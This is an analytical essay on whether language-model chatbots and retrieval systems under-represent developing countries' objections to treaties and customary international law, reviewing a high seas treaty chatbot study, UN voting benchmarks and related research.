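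In the General Assembly, the same tendency leads models to side with developing countries. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses resolutions that the United States opposed and China and Russia supported. All four models tested supported one that had passed by 172 votes to 7. They also supported a resolution on poverty, apparently because they gave more weight to its general aim than to reservations about the development policies around it. Those reservations came mainly from a powerful state.

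When a model's answers agree with adopted texts, they favour the states that won the argument over the wording. In the UN General Assembly, those are often the developing countries, as with the 1974 Declaration on a new economic order. Developing countries may not win in a treaty negotiated by consensus, where a few rich states can refuse to join.

### How retrieval chooses passages

Retrieval could bring back grievances that a model's training gave little weight. It could also make the problem worse, because it gives the model only a few passages to work from. A typical system works as follows:

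1. A program splits the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. When a user asks a question, the same model turns the question into a list of numbers.
4. The program compares the question's list with every passage's list and ranks the passages by similarity.
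5. It puts the top few passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from them.

A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point in the same direction.

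In a simplified example, each list has two numbers, one for how much the text is about benefit-sharing and one for how much it is about unfair procedure. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers without such clear meanings. An article of a treaty might be (4, 1), and a small state's protest about the negotiations (1, 4). The question "Does the treaty provide for fair and equitable benefit-sharing?" might be (3, 1). Its similarity to the article is 0.997 and to the protest 0.54, so the program puts the article first. If the user instead asks which states thought the negotiations unfair, the question might be (1, 3). The scores then swap, and the program puts the protest first.

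A question that uses the treaty's own words therefore tends to retrieve the treaty, while a protest about procedure may contain none of those words and so score low. The prompt has room for only a limited number of passages. If the program passes on ten, and 30 official passages score higher than the protest, the protest never reaches the model. This is more likely with UN documents because they repeat the same phrases, so several of the ten passages may be near-duplicates. Designers can reduce the problem by dropping the duplicates, or by letting the model run several searches with different wording, as many current assistants do.

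*The engine behind the answer*, an August 2026 test by Gazzetta and the Persian fact-checking service Factnameh, asked seven recent models 48 questions about Iranian politics, most of them in Persian. Another model scored each answer from 1, for agreeing with the Iranian state's account, to 3, for challenging it. When all seven models used the same search index, their average scores were almost identical, between 2.42 and 2.50. Among five models using their own search systems, the range was more than twice as wide, so much of the apparent difference between models came from their search systems.

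The wording of the question mattered more. Each topic had one question in the government's vocabulary, such as how "Iran's enemies" had exploited an event, and one in the opposition's. The average gap between answers to the two versions was 0.67 to 1.08 points when models used their own search, and it reached 1.5 for three models on the shared index. Gazzetta explains that when a question used the state's vocabulary, the search returned sources that used it too, and the models followed those sources. Even so, only 88 of the 1,152 answers agreed with the state's account.

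On the shared index, nearly a third of the citations went to outlets funded by foreign governments, such as BBC Persian and Radio Farda, and under 16% to sources linked to Iran, which is not what the studies of state media might suggest. So even in a country's own language, a search engine may favour what richer governments pay to publish. The results come from one day and one AI judge, and between 4% and 21% of questions received a different score when the researchers asked them again.

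Models sometimes answer without searching. Gemini searched for only 21% of the Persian questions, compared with 54% of the same questions in English. For the rest, it relied on what it had learned in training. A delegate who asks in a smaller language may therefore get an answer that uses none of the documents a search would have found, and may not be told that the model didn't search.

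## What tests of chatbots have found

The five-step argument grew out of one small experiment, in which Ziegler and colleagues built a chatbot to answer questions about the high seas treaty. Other researchers have since tested how models rank countries, predict votes and judge international disputes. The argument needs a comparison of how often models leave out the objections of weaker and stronger states, but no one seems to have published one.

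### How the high seas chatbot worked

Ziegler and colleagues released their study in March 2024. The journal *npj Ocean Sustainability* published a version in 2025, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Leveraging Technological Equity*. One of the researchers, Yoshitaka Ota, told the university that colleagues who worked with negotiators had asked whether ChatGPT was safe to use. Some of the researchers had already seen delegates at the UN use it to draft statements and produce whole presentations.

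The researchers gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, documents from the treaty's fifth and final negotiating session. These were the agreed text, earlier drafts, the results of small-group work, delegates' written proposals, statements by the parties and the conference president, and reports by Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The proposals set out what states had originally asked for, and the Bulletin's reporters were independent, so the collection held more than polite official texts.

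For each question, the model received up to 3,000 tokens of retrieved passages, or about 2,250 words. The limit was tight because GPT-3.5 could handle only 4,097 tokens at once, including the instructions and its answer. Current models can read a whole treaty and many statements about it, so an objection is less likely to be left out. The model's instructions were to act as "a helpful policy analyst", to answer from the passages and to assume that questions referred to the final draft.

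The researchers set the temperature at 0.3, which makes a model favour its most likely answer. Suppose a model would have a 40% chance of mentioning a criticism without this adjustment. If mentioning it is a single yes-or-no choice, a temperature of 0.3 lowers that chance to about 21%. One answer at this setting shows what the model tends to write, but not how likely it was to write something else.

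### What the chatbot answered

The study prints 15 of the chatbot's answers. Seven of them bear on developing countries' grievances.

| Subject | What the researchers asked | Gist of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-sharing | Whether the treaty had prioritised it | Yes, because the treaty provides for a mechanism, guidelines and reports |
| Benefit-sharing | The same, from the perspective of developing countries | Yes, "particularly for developing countries" |
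| Benefit-sharing | What Pacific island states had suggested, and why | They wanted a more ambitious system, easier access to funds, and technology |
| Environmental assessment | To explain the shortcomings of a process that was "a failure of the UN" | The premise was inaccurate, because the treaty offers developing countries help |
| Environmental assessment | What criticisms developing countries had | Three criticisms, each with reasons |
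| Common heritage | Whether marine genetic resources are the common heritage of mankind | Yes |
| Equity | Whether equity is a foundational concept of the treaty | Yes, though developing and developed countries disagreed |

The answer about developing countries' criticisms of environmental assessment is the fullest account of a grievance in the study. According to the chatbot, developing countries feared that assessments would burden states with little money and few experts. They also thought the rules might ignore how much they relied on the sea for their livelihoods. Some objected that an international scientific body might make decisions they wanted to make themselves and halt their activities without their consent.

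Ziegler and colleagues trace biased answers to three sources. The first is the underlying model, whose training text probably contains more from rich countries because they publish more online. The researchers think this explains the answer about equity, which they suspect repeats the language of corporate websites. The second is the collection of documents, in which rich countries' views take up more space and developing countries' complaints are missing, untranslated or softened by polite wording. They give the benefit-sharing answers as their example. The third is the design of the application and the wording of the question, which they illustrate with the two opposite answers about environmental assessment.

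They present this work as a preliminary exploration and call their commentary "somewhat speculative by necessity", since outsiders could not inspect GPT-3.5. They also say they were looking for ways the chatbot might favour developed countries and that they selected the examples. This is a reasonable way to identify possible problems, but it can't show how common they are.

### Checking the commentary against the treaty

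Some of the answers that Ziegler and colleagues criticise match the treaty's text more closely than their commentary suggests. The chatbot said equity was among the guiding principles in the preamble, and they point out that the word appears only in Article 7, which lists equity among the principles that guide the parties. The word "equity" is indeed not in the preamble, but the preamble does refer to "a just and equitable international economic order" and to the fair and equitable sharing of benefits from digital sequence information.

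The chatbot therefore got the location wrong, but its "yes" is defensible. Some scholars would go further. *Intergenerational and Intra-generational Equity Under the BBNJ Agreement* says the treaty shows "a profound commitment to sustainable equity". The treaty was in the chatbot's collection, so the answer could have come from there rather than from corporate websites. The answer also mentioned that delegates from developing and developed countries had "diverging opinions", so one of the answers the study presents as biased does report a dispute.

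The answer about common heritage is worse. The chatbot cited Articles 4 and 5, but Article 4 covers exceptions such as warships. It described provisions of Article 11, under which no state may claim sovereignty over these resources, and activities involving them are for the benefit of all humanity. Neither provision makes the resources common heritage, and the compromise wording of Article 7 leaves that question open. Ziegler and colleagues reasonably suggest that the model treated a legal principle as an ordinary phrase.

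This error favours the developing countries' legal position. A model biased towards the views of states with research fleets would more likely have answered no. The error could still hide a grievance, because a user who believes that developing countries got the principle they wanted has no reason to ask why some of them are dissatisfied.

Ziegler and colleagues treat the answer about Pacific island states as an improvement because it names a group and describes its demands. According to that answer, these states called for simplified approval procedures and "enhanced readiness of support", but the chatbot's previous answer had listed almost identical phrases as provisions of the treaty. Both phrases are in Article 52, on funding. The Pacific states may have proposed this wording and won its inclusion, or the model may have attributed the treaty's words to them. Ziegler and colleagues do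 not compare the answer with the states' own submissions, although these were in the collection. Either way, the answer reports a position without mentioning what these states failed to get or whether they thought the result unfair.

The first benefit-sharing answer also fits poorly with the explanation that the chatbot was echoing celebratory documents. Nearly everything in it describes provisions of the treaty or its drafts, such as elections to a committee and the reports that the committee must write. It refers to a "mechanism", the term used in earlier drafts, where the adopted text sets up a committee. Ziegler and colleagues cite the heading "Marine Genetic Resources, Including the Fair and Equitable Sharing of Benefits" as an example of a ceremonial nicety, but it is the title of Part II of the treaty. The question used the treaty's vocabulary, so it probably retrieved the treaty's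 articles, as often happens in retrieval. The answer would then be one-sided because legal provisions do not record who disliked them. The second benefit-sharing answer is slightly celebratory, since it mentions money set aside by the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that the commentary misnames.

### Whether the grievances were out of reach

Ziegler and colleagues write that developing countries' grievances about benefit-sharing are "largely undocumented", so the chatbot had nothing to draw on. Their own experiment gives reason to doubt this, because the chatbot supplied criticisms of environmental assessment when they asked for them. Its use of theabbreviation "IFBs" suggests that it found these criticisms in the documents. The answer ends with a wish to avoid duplicating "existing IFBs", which is how negotiators referred to other legal instruments, frameworks and bodies.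 Few people outside the talks would use the term. The one complete prompt that the study prints includes a proposal by the High Seas Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, that contains the same abbreviation.

The collection therefore probably included at least some complaints about environmental assessment, which the chatbot left out when the question took a different form. However, the study doesn't trace the three criticisms to particular statements, so the model may have inferred some of them or attributed the view of a few countries to all.

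The two questions about environmental assessment differed in what they asked for as well as in tone, although the study describes them as substantially the same apart from tone. The hostile question included the claim that the process was a failure and asked why, so a chatbot that found the claim unsupported had reason to reject it. The softer question asked what criticisms developing countries had, which a chatbot can answer without accepting any of them.

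Tone may therefore not have been the deciding factor. The second benefit-sharing question was polite and named developing countries, but it asked whether the treaty had prioritised the subject, and the answer contained no criticism. The printed examples do not include the obvious next question, which is what criticisms developing countries had of benefit-sharing. An answer as full as the one about environmental assessment would have shown that users could get the grievances by asking for them. If the chatbot had found none, the claim that the grievances were undocumented would be much stronger.

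Ordinary error is another possible explanation. When the researchers asked how many members the benefit-sharing committee would have, the chatbot said the documents did not specify a number. The treaty sets it at 15, and the passage was in the model's prompt. On another question, it gave two rival definitions from the drafts instead of the final one. Diplomatic politeness does not explain these mistakes, and a model that misses the size of a committee may miss a protest for the same reason. We cannot tell from the study whether the model misses protests by weak states more often than other facts.

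Each printed answer appears to come from a single run, and the study reports no counts and tests no second treaty for comparison. The researchers judged the answers themselves, knowing what they were looking for. Users could see the retrieved passages on the chatbot's web page, but the study doesn't include the passages for the disputed answers, so readers can't tell whether the search missed the criticisms or the model left them out.

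Ziegler and colleagues also tried GPT-4 and a version of GPT-3.5 that could read more text. They report that both were somewhat less error-prone but that the biases persisted, though they give no examples or figures. They expected future improvements to make little difference to bias, but could not test this because those models did not yet exist. A repeat today could use newer models and would have more documents to work with. For example, South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, reports that these countries used a preparatory session in August 2025 to "press a clear message" about how the treaty should work.

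Later statements about the study have been more confident than the study was. Ota told the University of Rhode Island that, with a major publication, "we know that this technology is biased". The university's article also describes a figure in the journal version with questions about how the treaty could affect human rights abuses for countries such as Thailand and the United States. Comparing countries is a step forward, but these questions concern abuses rather than objections to the treaty. The original experiment shows that a chatbot with relevant documents can describe a contested treaty without mentioning the dispute, but not that this happens systematically or harms weaker states more.

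### Tests of how models rank and describe countries

Larger experiments have found that chatbots favour rich countries in other ways. *The Silicon Gaze* (2026), by Francisco Kerche, Matthew Zook and Mark Graham, reports on over 20 million responses from ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to compare places, for example on how intelligent or attractive their people were. ChatGPT tended to rank richer places, such as the United States and Western Europe, highly, and ranked much of Africa low.

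With so many responses, the rankings are unlikely to be due to chance. They show that models learn to associate wealth with merit, which might affect how seriously the models treat a country's complaints, but the experiment did not test that. A model could rank Norway above Malawi on every quality and still report Malawi's complaint about a trade deal in full.

A study of conservation is more relevant here because it examined whose knowledge a chatbot used. In *AI chatbots contribute to global conservation injustices*, Urzedo, Sworna and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT about restoring damaged ecosystems. More than two-thirds of its answers relied on male academics at American universities. Evidence from low-income and lower-middle-income countries accounted for 7%, and the experience of Indigenous peoples and local communities for 2%. About 60% of the answers described optimistic results.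 CSIRO, the Australian science agency whose researchers took part, links the work to debates about environmental justice in its announcement, *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*.

If a chatbot draws little on people in poor countries, it will probably miss some of what they object to. The optimism also resembles that of the high seas chatbot. But the percentages don't show whether ChatGPT added to an existing imbalance, because American universities publish a great deal about conservation, and a fair sample of the published research might also contain few studies from low-income countries. The study used an early version of ChatGPT.

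Smaller tests show that a measure can easily mislead. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, for eight statistics, such as private investment in AI, on each of 213 countries and territories. Of the model's 1,704 answers, 11.4% gave a number or fact and 44% amounted to "I don't know". Of the 30 places with the highest refusal rates, ten were in sub-Saharan Africa and eight in Latin America and the Caribbean.

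Hung concludes that poorer countries suffer more from gaps in the model's knowledge. But the questions were about figures from 2025, and Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, so "I don't know" was usually the right answer. Hung did not check whether the numbers the model gave were correct. The rankings are also unstable because there were only eight questions per country. Angola, for example, is among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most factual answers.

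Wijewickrema (2026), in *Myth, reality, or in between*, found less of a difference between regions. ChatGPT's answers about 98 countries were similar in length across regions, and most users surveyed did not perceive geographical bias, although some in East Asia and South America were concerned about it. Equal length is weak evidence of equal treatment, since a model can write 300 words about a country without mentioning anything its government complains about. Users are also unlikely to notice an omission unless they already know what is missing.

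### Tests of how models judge disputes

In *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) compared five models for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy research institute. Three came from Western companies (ChatGPT, Llama and Mistral) and two from Chinese companies (Qwen and Doubao). Ülgen gave each model ten prompts on subjects such as NATO, Taiwan and AI chip exports, and asked it to take a firm position.

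The answers varied with the model's origin, but not consistently. Doubao's answers stayed close to official Chinese views. Llama's were sometimes written as though on behalf of the American government, yet they condemned NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as unlawful more firmly than ChatGPT's did. Answers from Mistral, a French model, described the intervention as lawful. Qwen's answers called Russia's concerns about NATO's expansion "not entirely valid" in English but "reasonable" in Chinese.

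Two of the ten prompts are about grievances: Russia's objection to NATO's expansion and the charge that China "benefited unfairly from globalization". Both concern large powers, and none of the ten is about a small state's complaint over a treaty. Ülgen also asked the models whether they agreed with claims, which does not show whether they would mention them unprompted. ChatGPT usually set out arguments on both sides even when told to take a position, so it reported complaints that it did not endorse.

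UN records allow a more systematic test. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, built a set of tasks from Security Council drafts, votes and speeches between 1994 and 2024 and presented it at AAAI, a large AI conference. The tasks follow a resolution through its three stages:

- **Drafting.** A model reads a draft, takes the role of the country that wrote it and picks a co-author from a list. GPT-4o was right 73% of the time with two candidates and 46% with five.
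- **Voting.** A model takes the role of a Council member and votes, or predicts whether the Council will adopt the draft.
- **Discussion.** A model writes the statement that a country would make to explain its vote.

The voting task has a problem that any test of dissent will share, because nearly 98% of the 17,430 votes were in favour. A model that always voted yes would be almost perfectly accurate and would miss every objection. Liang and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions in each category:

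balanced accuracy = (correct share of yes votes + correct share of no votes + correct share of abstentions) ÷ 3

The conference version lists GPT-4o at 0.823 for individual votes and 0.677 for predicting adoption, but these two columns seem to be swapped. A simple model scores 0.333 in the adoption column. Always guessing the same answer gives that score when there are three options, (1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3, but adoption has only two. The appendix of the longer version gives 0.677 for votes, which is consistent with a swap.

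That longer version, also titled *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), compares regions. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy in predicting votes was 0.690 on drafts by non-Western countries and 0.537 on drafts by the UN's mostly rich Western group. It predicted adoption about equally well for both, at 0.824 and 0.815. The results are grouped by who wrote the draft rather than who voted, so the lower score on Western drafts doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4o understands Western countries less well. It may have misjudged how developing countries, or Russia and China, would react to those drafts. The whole dataset has only 16 votes against and 391 abstentions, so a few cases can change the score a lot.

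The discussion task is more relevant to grievances, because a country that dislikes a text often explains why after the vote. Liang and colleagues collected 7,394 real statements and measured how similar each model's version was in wording and meaning. The best models scored about 0.62 out of 1 for similarity of meaning. This score doesn't show whether the models kept a country's objection, because a generated speech could share the subject, tone and most of the vocabulary of the real one but omit the single sentence in which the country complained. Researchers could mark the complaints in these statements and count how many the models reproduced.

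When models vote without being assigned a country, they show no general preference for rich countries' positions. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* had four models vote this way on 5,555 contested General Assembly resolutions. GPT-5 supported 97.3% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 88.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.8%, while DeepSeek supported 37.8%. On the main measure, all four models' votes were further from those of the United States than from those of any other permanent member of the Security Council. Measured by simple agreement, GPT-5's closest match was Timor-Leste, and Kiribati and Tuvalu were among the closest for Claude and Gemini.

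The models vote like small states mostly because both support nearly everything the UN General Assembly adopts. Each model also voted only once per resolution, on a single English prompt. Even so, a model that had absorbed the outlook of rich governments would be unlikely to vote this way. The prompt required a one-word answer without justification, so the test shows that GPT-5 often votes like Timor-Leste but not whether it could explain Timor-Leste's grievances.

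Newer benchmarks are more relevant to the subject. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) states what an unbiased result would look like, which the high seas study did not do. *TradeVerse* (2026) covers political negotiation in international trade, where many complaints are on record. Among the tests on recent models, the experiment by Nanda and colleagues may have the most suitable format. They knew which treaty provisions were relevant and could count the ones that each model missed. A test of grievances needs a similar list of relevant objections.

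### A test of the missing comparison

In a better test, researchers would first choose perhaps ten treaties, some famous and some obscure, and list the objections that states recorded to each one, using explanations of position, proposals, meeting records and independent reports. Former delegates from both sides could then check which objections were important enough to belong in a good answer. Making the list before questioning a model would prevent researchers from deciding what is missing after they have read its answer.

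The list has to include powerful states' objections as a control. For example, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that in the high seas treaty talks, Russia distanced itself from the consensus and Nicaragua complained that the process was unfair to smaller countries. If a model leaves out both objections equally often, it may be omitting objections in general. If it usually mentions Russia's but not Nicaragua's, that is evidence that it under-represents less powerful states. One pair proves little, because newspapers write more about Russia and that could also explain the difference. Researchers would need many pairs of objections that received similar amounts of coverage.

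For each treaty, a model would answer a neutral question about how states regarded the outcome, a pointed question about developing countries' criticisms, and an equally pointed one about powerful states' criticisms. The basic measure is simple:

gap = share of powerful states' objections mentioned − share of weaker states' objections mentioned

Suppose that on the neutral question a model mentions 60% of powerful states' objections and 45% of weaker states', a gap of 15 percentage points. If both shares rise to 90% on the pointed questions, the model could produce the weaker states' objections but left many of them out of its neutral answer. If the powerful states' share rises to 90% but the weaker states' rises only to 50%, asking a better question can't close the gap.

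Changing what the model receives would help to locate the cause.

| What the model receives | What an omission would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the question | The model did not learn the objection, or does not volunteer it |
| A search of official records | The records lack the objection, the search missed it or the model left it out |
| A search that also covers journalism and research | The wider collection did not help, or the model left it out |
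| The passages that contain the objections | The model had the objection in front of it and left it out |

Repeated runs matter because a model's answers vary. If a model omits an objection in a single run, it might still, by the usual statistical standard, mention that objection up to 95% of the time. If it omits the objection in 20 independent runs, that upper limit falls to about 14%. But more runs cannot make up for testing too few objections. With 30 objections on each side, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 100 on each side, the same gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, which is about the least that researchers would normally accept. Studies actually need somewhat more than 100 on each side, because objections to the same treaty resemble one another.

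A vague phrase such as "some countries had concerns" should not count as a full mention. Scorers should not know the purpose of the test or, where possible, see the names of the countries. They should also count invented complaints, because otherwise a model that attributed the same standard grievances to every small state would get an excellent score. A few questions about complaints that nobody made would expose such a model.

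Such a test would measure only whether models report written objections, so researchers would need interviews to cover unwritten ones. Ten treaties, three questions, four sets of documents and 20 runs would produce 2,400 answers per model, far fewer than the 20 million in *The Silicon Gaze*. Compiling the list of objections would account for most of the cost because it requires people who know the negotiations.

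## Effects on answers about international law and development

Leaving out an objection does the most damage when the answer depends on how many states objected, as it often does in questions about customary international law. Lawyers infer this unwritten law from what states do and from whether states accept that practice as law. It can bind states that have signed no treaty, so a government that never comments on a new practice may later be told that it agreed to it.

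### How silence can count as consent

To show that a customary rule exists, a lawyer needs evidence that states generally follow a practice and that they do so because they believe the law requires or permits it (*opinio juris*). Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, for example, but nobody thinks they have a legal duty to, so the habit creates no rule.

The standard guide is the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). It requires practice to be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent", but sets no minimum number of states. Not every state has to take part, but those that do should represent the different regions and interests involved. Acceptance of the practice as law must also be broad and representative, with little or no objection.

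Most states say nothing about most legal claims, so it matters a lot how lawyers interpret silence. Under conclusion 10, a failure to react over time may be evidence of acceptance if two conditions hold. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the practice harmed the state's rights or interests. Second, the state must have known of the practice and had enough time and ability to respond. A state whose foreign ministry has two international lawyers will often not meet the second condition.

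Portugal doubted that these conditions would protect poorer states. According to the UN General Assembly's *Summary record of the 21st meeting* (2018), which covers a debate in the Assembly's legal committee, Portugal's delegate warned that counting silence could burden states without the means to react and increase inequality, "even if unintentionally". Czechia also had reservations, because a state's failure to react can take different forms and mean different things. Mauritius described a practical difficulty, which is that the Commission's long annual report is written in "arcane language" and usually comes out in mid-September, when delegations are preparing for the Assembly's busiest weeks. That December the Assembly "took note" of the conclusions, which stops short of endorsing them. It also encouraged states to support published collections of their legal practice, according to the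 International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law*, a summary of the project's history.

A protest doesn't have to be public to have legal effect. The *Draft conclusions* require only that other states know of a state's conduct, and they list diplomatic correspondence as evidence of what a state accepts. An unpublished letter of protest can show that a government rejected another's claim, even though no chatbot could find the letter. A complaint that never leaves the ministry has no such effect, so undocumented perspectives are missing from legal assessments as well as from language models' answers.

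### An invented case

Suppose some states begin removing other countries' dead satellites from orbit without permission. Twenty-five states approve in writing, 5 object and 160 say nothing. A chatbot with poor reasoning might answer that the law allows this because 185 of the 190 states (97%) have approved or not objected, even though only 25 (13%) have approved.

A correct answer depends on why the 160 states were silent. Suppose research showed the following:

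| Group | States | What their response shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in writing | 25 | Acceptance, if they were describing the law and not just a sensible policy |
| Objected | 5 | Rejection |
| Silent, own no satellites | 90 | Nothing, because they had little reason to react |
| Silent, own satellites, but lacked the knowledge, time or staff to respond | 40 | Nothing |
| Silent, own satellites and could have responded | 30 | Possibly acceptance |

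Silence may be evidence of acceptance for only 30 states. Adding the 25 that approved gives at most 55 states, or 29% of the total. The views of 130 are unknown.

A rule may still exist. States without satellites have little at stake, and custom does not require every state to take part. Of the 60 states whose response is informative, 55 may accept the practice. A lawyer would ask whether those states come from different regions, whether the ones removing satellites believe they have a legal right to do so, and who the five objectors are. The Commission treats the practice of "specially affected" states, those most involved in an activity, as indispensable evidence. If the five objectors own many of the satellites at risk, their opposition could prevent a rule from forming. The Commission adds that "specially affected" does not mean powerful, but in space the two groups overlap because few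 poor countries own many satellites.

The count of statements may also be wrong. If approving states publish their views in English and objecting states voice theirs at a regional meeting, a search might find 24 of the 25 approvals but only 2 of the 5 objections. The search would then give the model 12 approvals for every objection, when the actual ratio is 5 to 1.

Under the persistent objector rule, a state is exempt from a customary rule if it objects while the rule is forming and keeps objecting. A government that complains only in private gets no exemption. A chatbot that reports no persistent objectors may therefore be right about the law even if several governments resented the rule from the beginning.

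Carelessly treating silence as consent can also help less powerful states. If developing countries claimed a right to compensation for falling space debris, a chatbot might count rich states' silence as consent. That inference would often be safer than inferring consent from a poor state's silence, since a government with a large legal department can't easily argue that it was unable to respond.

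### Chimni and Third World approaches

Lawyers neglected poorer states' views long before language models existed. Chimni (2018) argues in *Customary International Law* that all states' practice now counts in principle, but that Western practice still dominates. Many developing countries lack the money and staff to collect, translate and publish records of their statements and actions. The International Law Commission raised the problem in 1949 and 1950, and almost seventy years later its requests for material were still getting a limited response. If most states' records are unavailable, their dissent may be too, and a rule based on the practice of a few Western countries can look representative.

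The best evidence Chimni cites is Ryan Scoville's study of American federal courts. Scoville found that judges relied heavily on what other parts of the US government had said about customary international law, rarely examined foreign practice directly, and looked mostly at Western democracies when they did. A chatbot that did the same would be repeating the judges' habit, which matters when evaluating chatbots because the realistic alternative is often a lawyer with the same few sources.

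Some of Chimni's objections would remain even with better records. Latin American countries objected continuously to rules on state responsibility in the late nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Lawyers knew of these objections but gave them no effect, and other states treated the countries as bound anyway. Chimni also thinks that Western countries benefited most from the persistent objector rule, which emerged after 1945, because developing countries rarely have the staff to track a new rule while it forms.

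Chimni's larger thesis is that customary international law developed in nineteenth-century Europe to serve expanding capitalism and still protects the interests of rich capitalist states. The article offers this as a set of hypotheses with initial evidence, and the point about missing records does not depend on it.

Two replies to Chimni accept some of the criticism but reject the proposed solution, which would give more weight to UN resolutions and the practices of global civil society. Kelly (2018), whose earlier work Chimni cites with approval, objects that this method does not test whether states follow a rule or regard it as law. Kelly adds that members of non-governmental organisations are generally neither elected nor broadly representative. Paulus and a co-author (2018) dispute Chimni's account of power and the legitimacy of the new kind of custom. Kelly's objection also applies to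 chatbots, because a model that quoted campaigners in place of missing government statements would describe the dispute more fully but the law less accurately.

Chimni is a leading figure in Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL). Anghie, Chimni and colleagues set out the school's main claims in the *Introduction* to a research handbook on the subject. They write that international law helped justify colonial rule, and that its rules and institutions still reproduce some of the resulting inequality. They say scholars should therefore examine who gains and loses from each rule, recover the work of earlier Third World lawyers, and propose rules that would serve formerly colonised peoples better. They also acknowledge that most of the best-known TWAIL scholarship comes from people trained or based in the Global North.

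Some lawyers who advise developing countries accept this history but find it of little use when drafting submissions and negotiating positions. They complain that Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) scholars diagnose the problem without offering legal arguments or a programme. Chatbots may have a similar limitation. TWAIL's broad criticisms are easy to find in English, so a model can explain why developing countries distrust the law on foreign investment. But a lawyer can't learn from those criticisms whether Ghana objected to a particular rule, or in what terms.

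### What two chatbots got right and wrong

In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary law and judged the answers against their own expertise. Both chatbots were mostly right about well-known rules, answering that custom prohibits torture but not the death penalty. Deeks and Hollis then suggested treating the countries that still execute people as persistent objectors. ChatGPT declined because widespread disagreement is different from a few states dissenting from an accepted rule. This suggests that ChatGPT had learned more about dissent than the careless answer on satellites would indicate.

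ChatGPT also found some material on the practice of countries that lawyers often overlook. It cited Nigeria's Anti-Torture Act of 2017 and described complaints that the authorities did not enforce it.

ChatGPT did much worse when it had to show what governments believed. One question was about the rule that a state is responsible for armed groups and other private actors that it directs or controls. ChatGPT listed ten countries, including Kenya, Pakistan, Indonesia and Mexico, as examples of support for the rule across the Global South. When Deeks and Hollis asked for sources, it gave a single link for all ten, to a University of Pretoria report on the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. The report contained no evidence of the countries' views on the rule. ChatGPT then suggested the record of an African Union meeting, which did not mention the subject either.

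ChatGPT reported, without evidence, that the ten governments consented to the rule. They may well accept it, as it has wide support, but a user preparing a legal brief could have counted ten developing countries in favour when the sources showed nothing about any of them.

The chatbots made similar mistakes about rich countries. ChatGPT wrote that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-mile territorial sea, then wrote that it had no evidence of this. Meta AI cited an International Court of Justice ruling that does not exist. Deeks and Hollis did not run matched tests on rich and poor states, so we can't tell from their results which group the chatbots misrepresent more often. They had hoped that the technology would "democratize" the search for customary international law by drawing on more countries' practice, but concluded that it did not yet do so.

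Deeks and Hollis suspect that the amount of text on a legal question influences a model more than who wrote it. On human rights, they think this may favour campaigners and scholars over governments, whose views carry more legal weight, but they say they lack the data to prove it. If they are right, models under-represent official views on human rights, which is the opposite of what the argument about diplomatic documents implies. Under either argument, models could neglect the views of developing countries' governments.

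In a second experiment, ChatGPT drafted an extradition treaty between the United States and China. Deeks and Hollis were impressed by a clause that would let either country refuse to hand over someone who faced persecution. ChatGPT justified the clause mainly by citing American concerns about China. The United States has 116 extradition treaties, so a model has plenty of American wording to imitate. A small state that asked for a draft might therefore start from its stronger partner's usual terms, though nobody seems to have tested this.

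The version of ChatGPT in these experiments had information only up to July 2024. Current assistants usually search for sources and link to them, which makes a false citation easier to catch.

### The Global Environment Facility

Development questions raise the same problem of whose account a model repeats, though their answers rarely depend on counting states. The Global Environment Facility is a fund through which governments, mostly rich ones, pay for environmental projects in developing countries. It is also one of the funding sources for carrying out the high seas treaty.

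Ziegler and colleagues object that their chatbot mentioned the Facility's money for ratifying the treaty but left out a controversy. They write, without citing a source, that the Facility attaches difficult conditions to its money, that each country can get only one grant, and that many of developing countries' problems with the Facility "are not documented".

The statement about grants is wrong as a general description. Since 2010 the Facility has given eligible countries an allocation for each four-year funding period, which they can divide among several projects. Ziegler and colleagues may have had a particular type of grant in mind.

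The conditions on Global Environment Facility grants are controversial, and the controversy is well documented. The Facility pays only the "incremental cost" of a project, the extra cost of producing an environmental benefit for the whole world. Suppose a government plans a $50 million port, and protecting a nearby coral reef would raise the price to $65 million. The Facility might pay the additional $15 million. It could truthfully call this a grant to protect the reef, but the government would still have to find the other $50 million and prove how much of the additional $15 million benefits other countries. In 2006 the Facility's own evaluation office found widespread confusion about how to calculate incremental cost, and concluded that the calculations added little to the design of projects.

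Another evaluation from the same period found that a typical large project took more than five years to go from proposal to launch. In 2008 the office reviewed a system that gave some countries their own allocations and made others, including most small states, share a pool. The system had strengthened control over projects for countries with their own allocations, but its effect for those sharing the pool was neutral or harmful.

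Developing countries also criticised the Facility in negotiations. In 2008 the Group of 77 and China proposed a new financial mechanism for the UN climate convention that would be fully accountable to the convention's members and give recipients direct access to money. The Facility answered to its own council and channelled money through agencies such as the World Bank, so the proposal implied criticism of both arrangements. The climate conference uses more polite language in its decisions, repeatedly asking the Facility to simplify and speed up its procedures, which an experienced reader will recognise as a complaint about delay.

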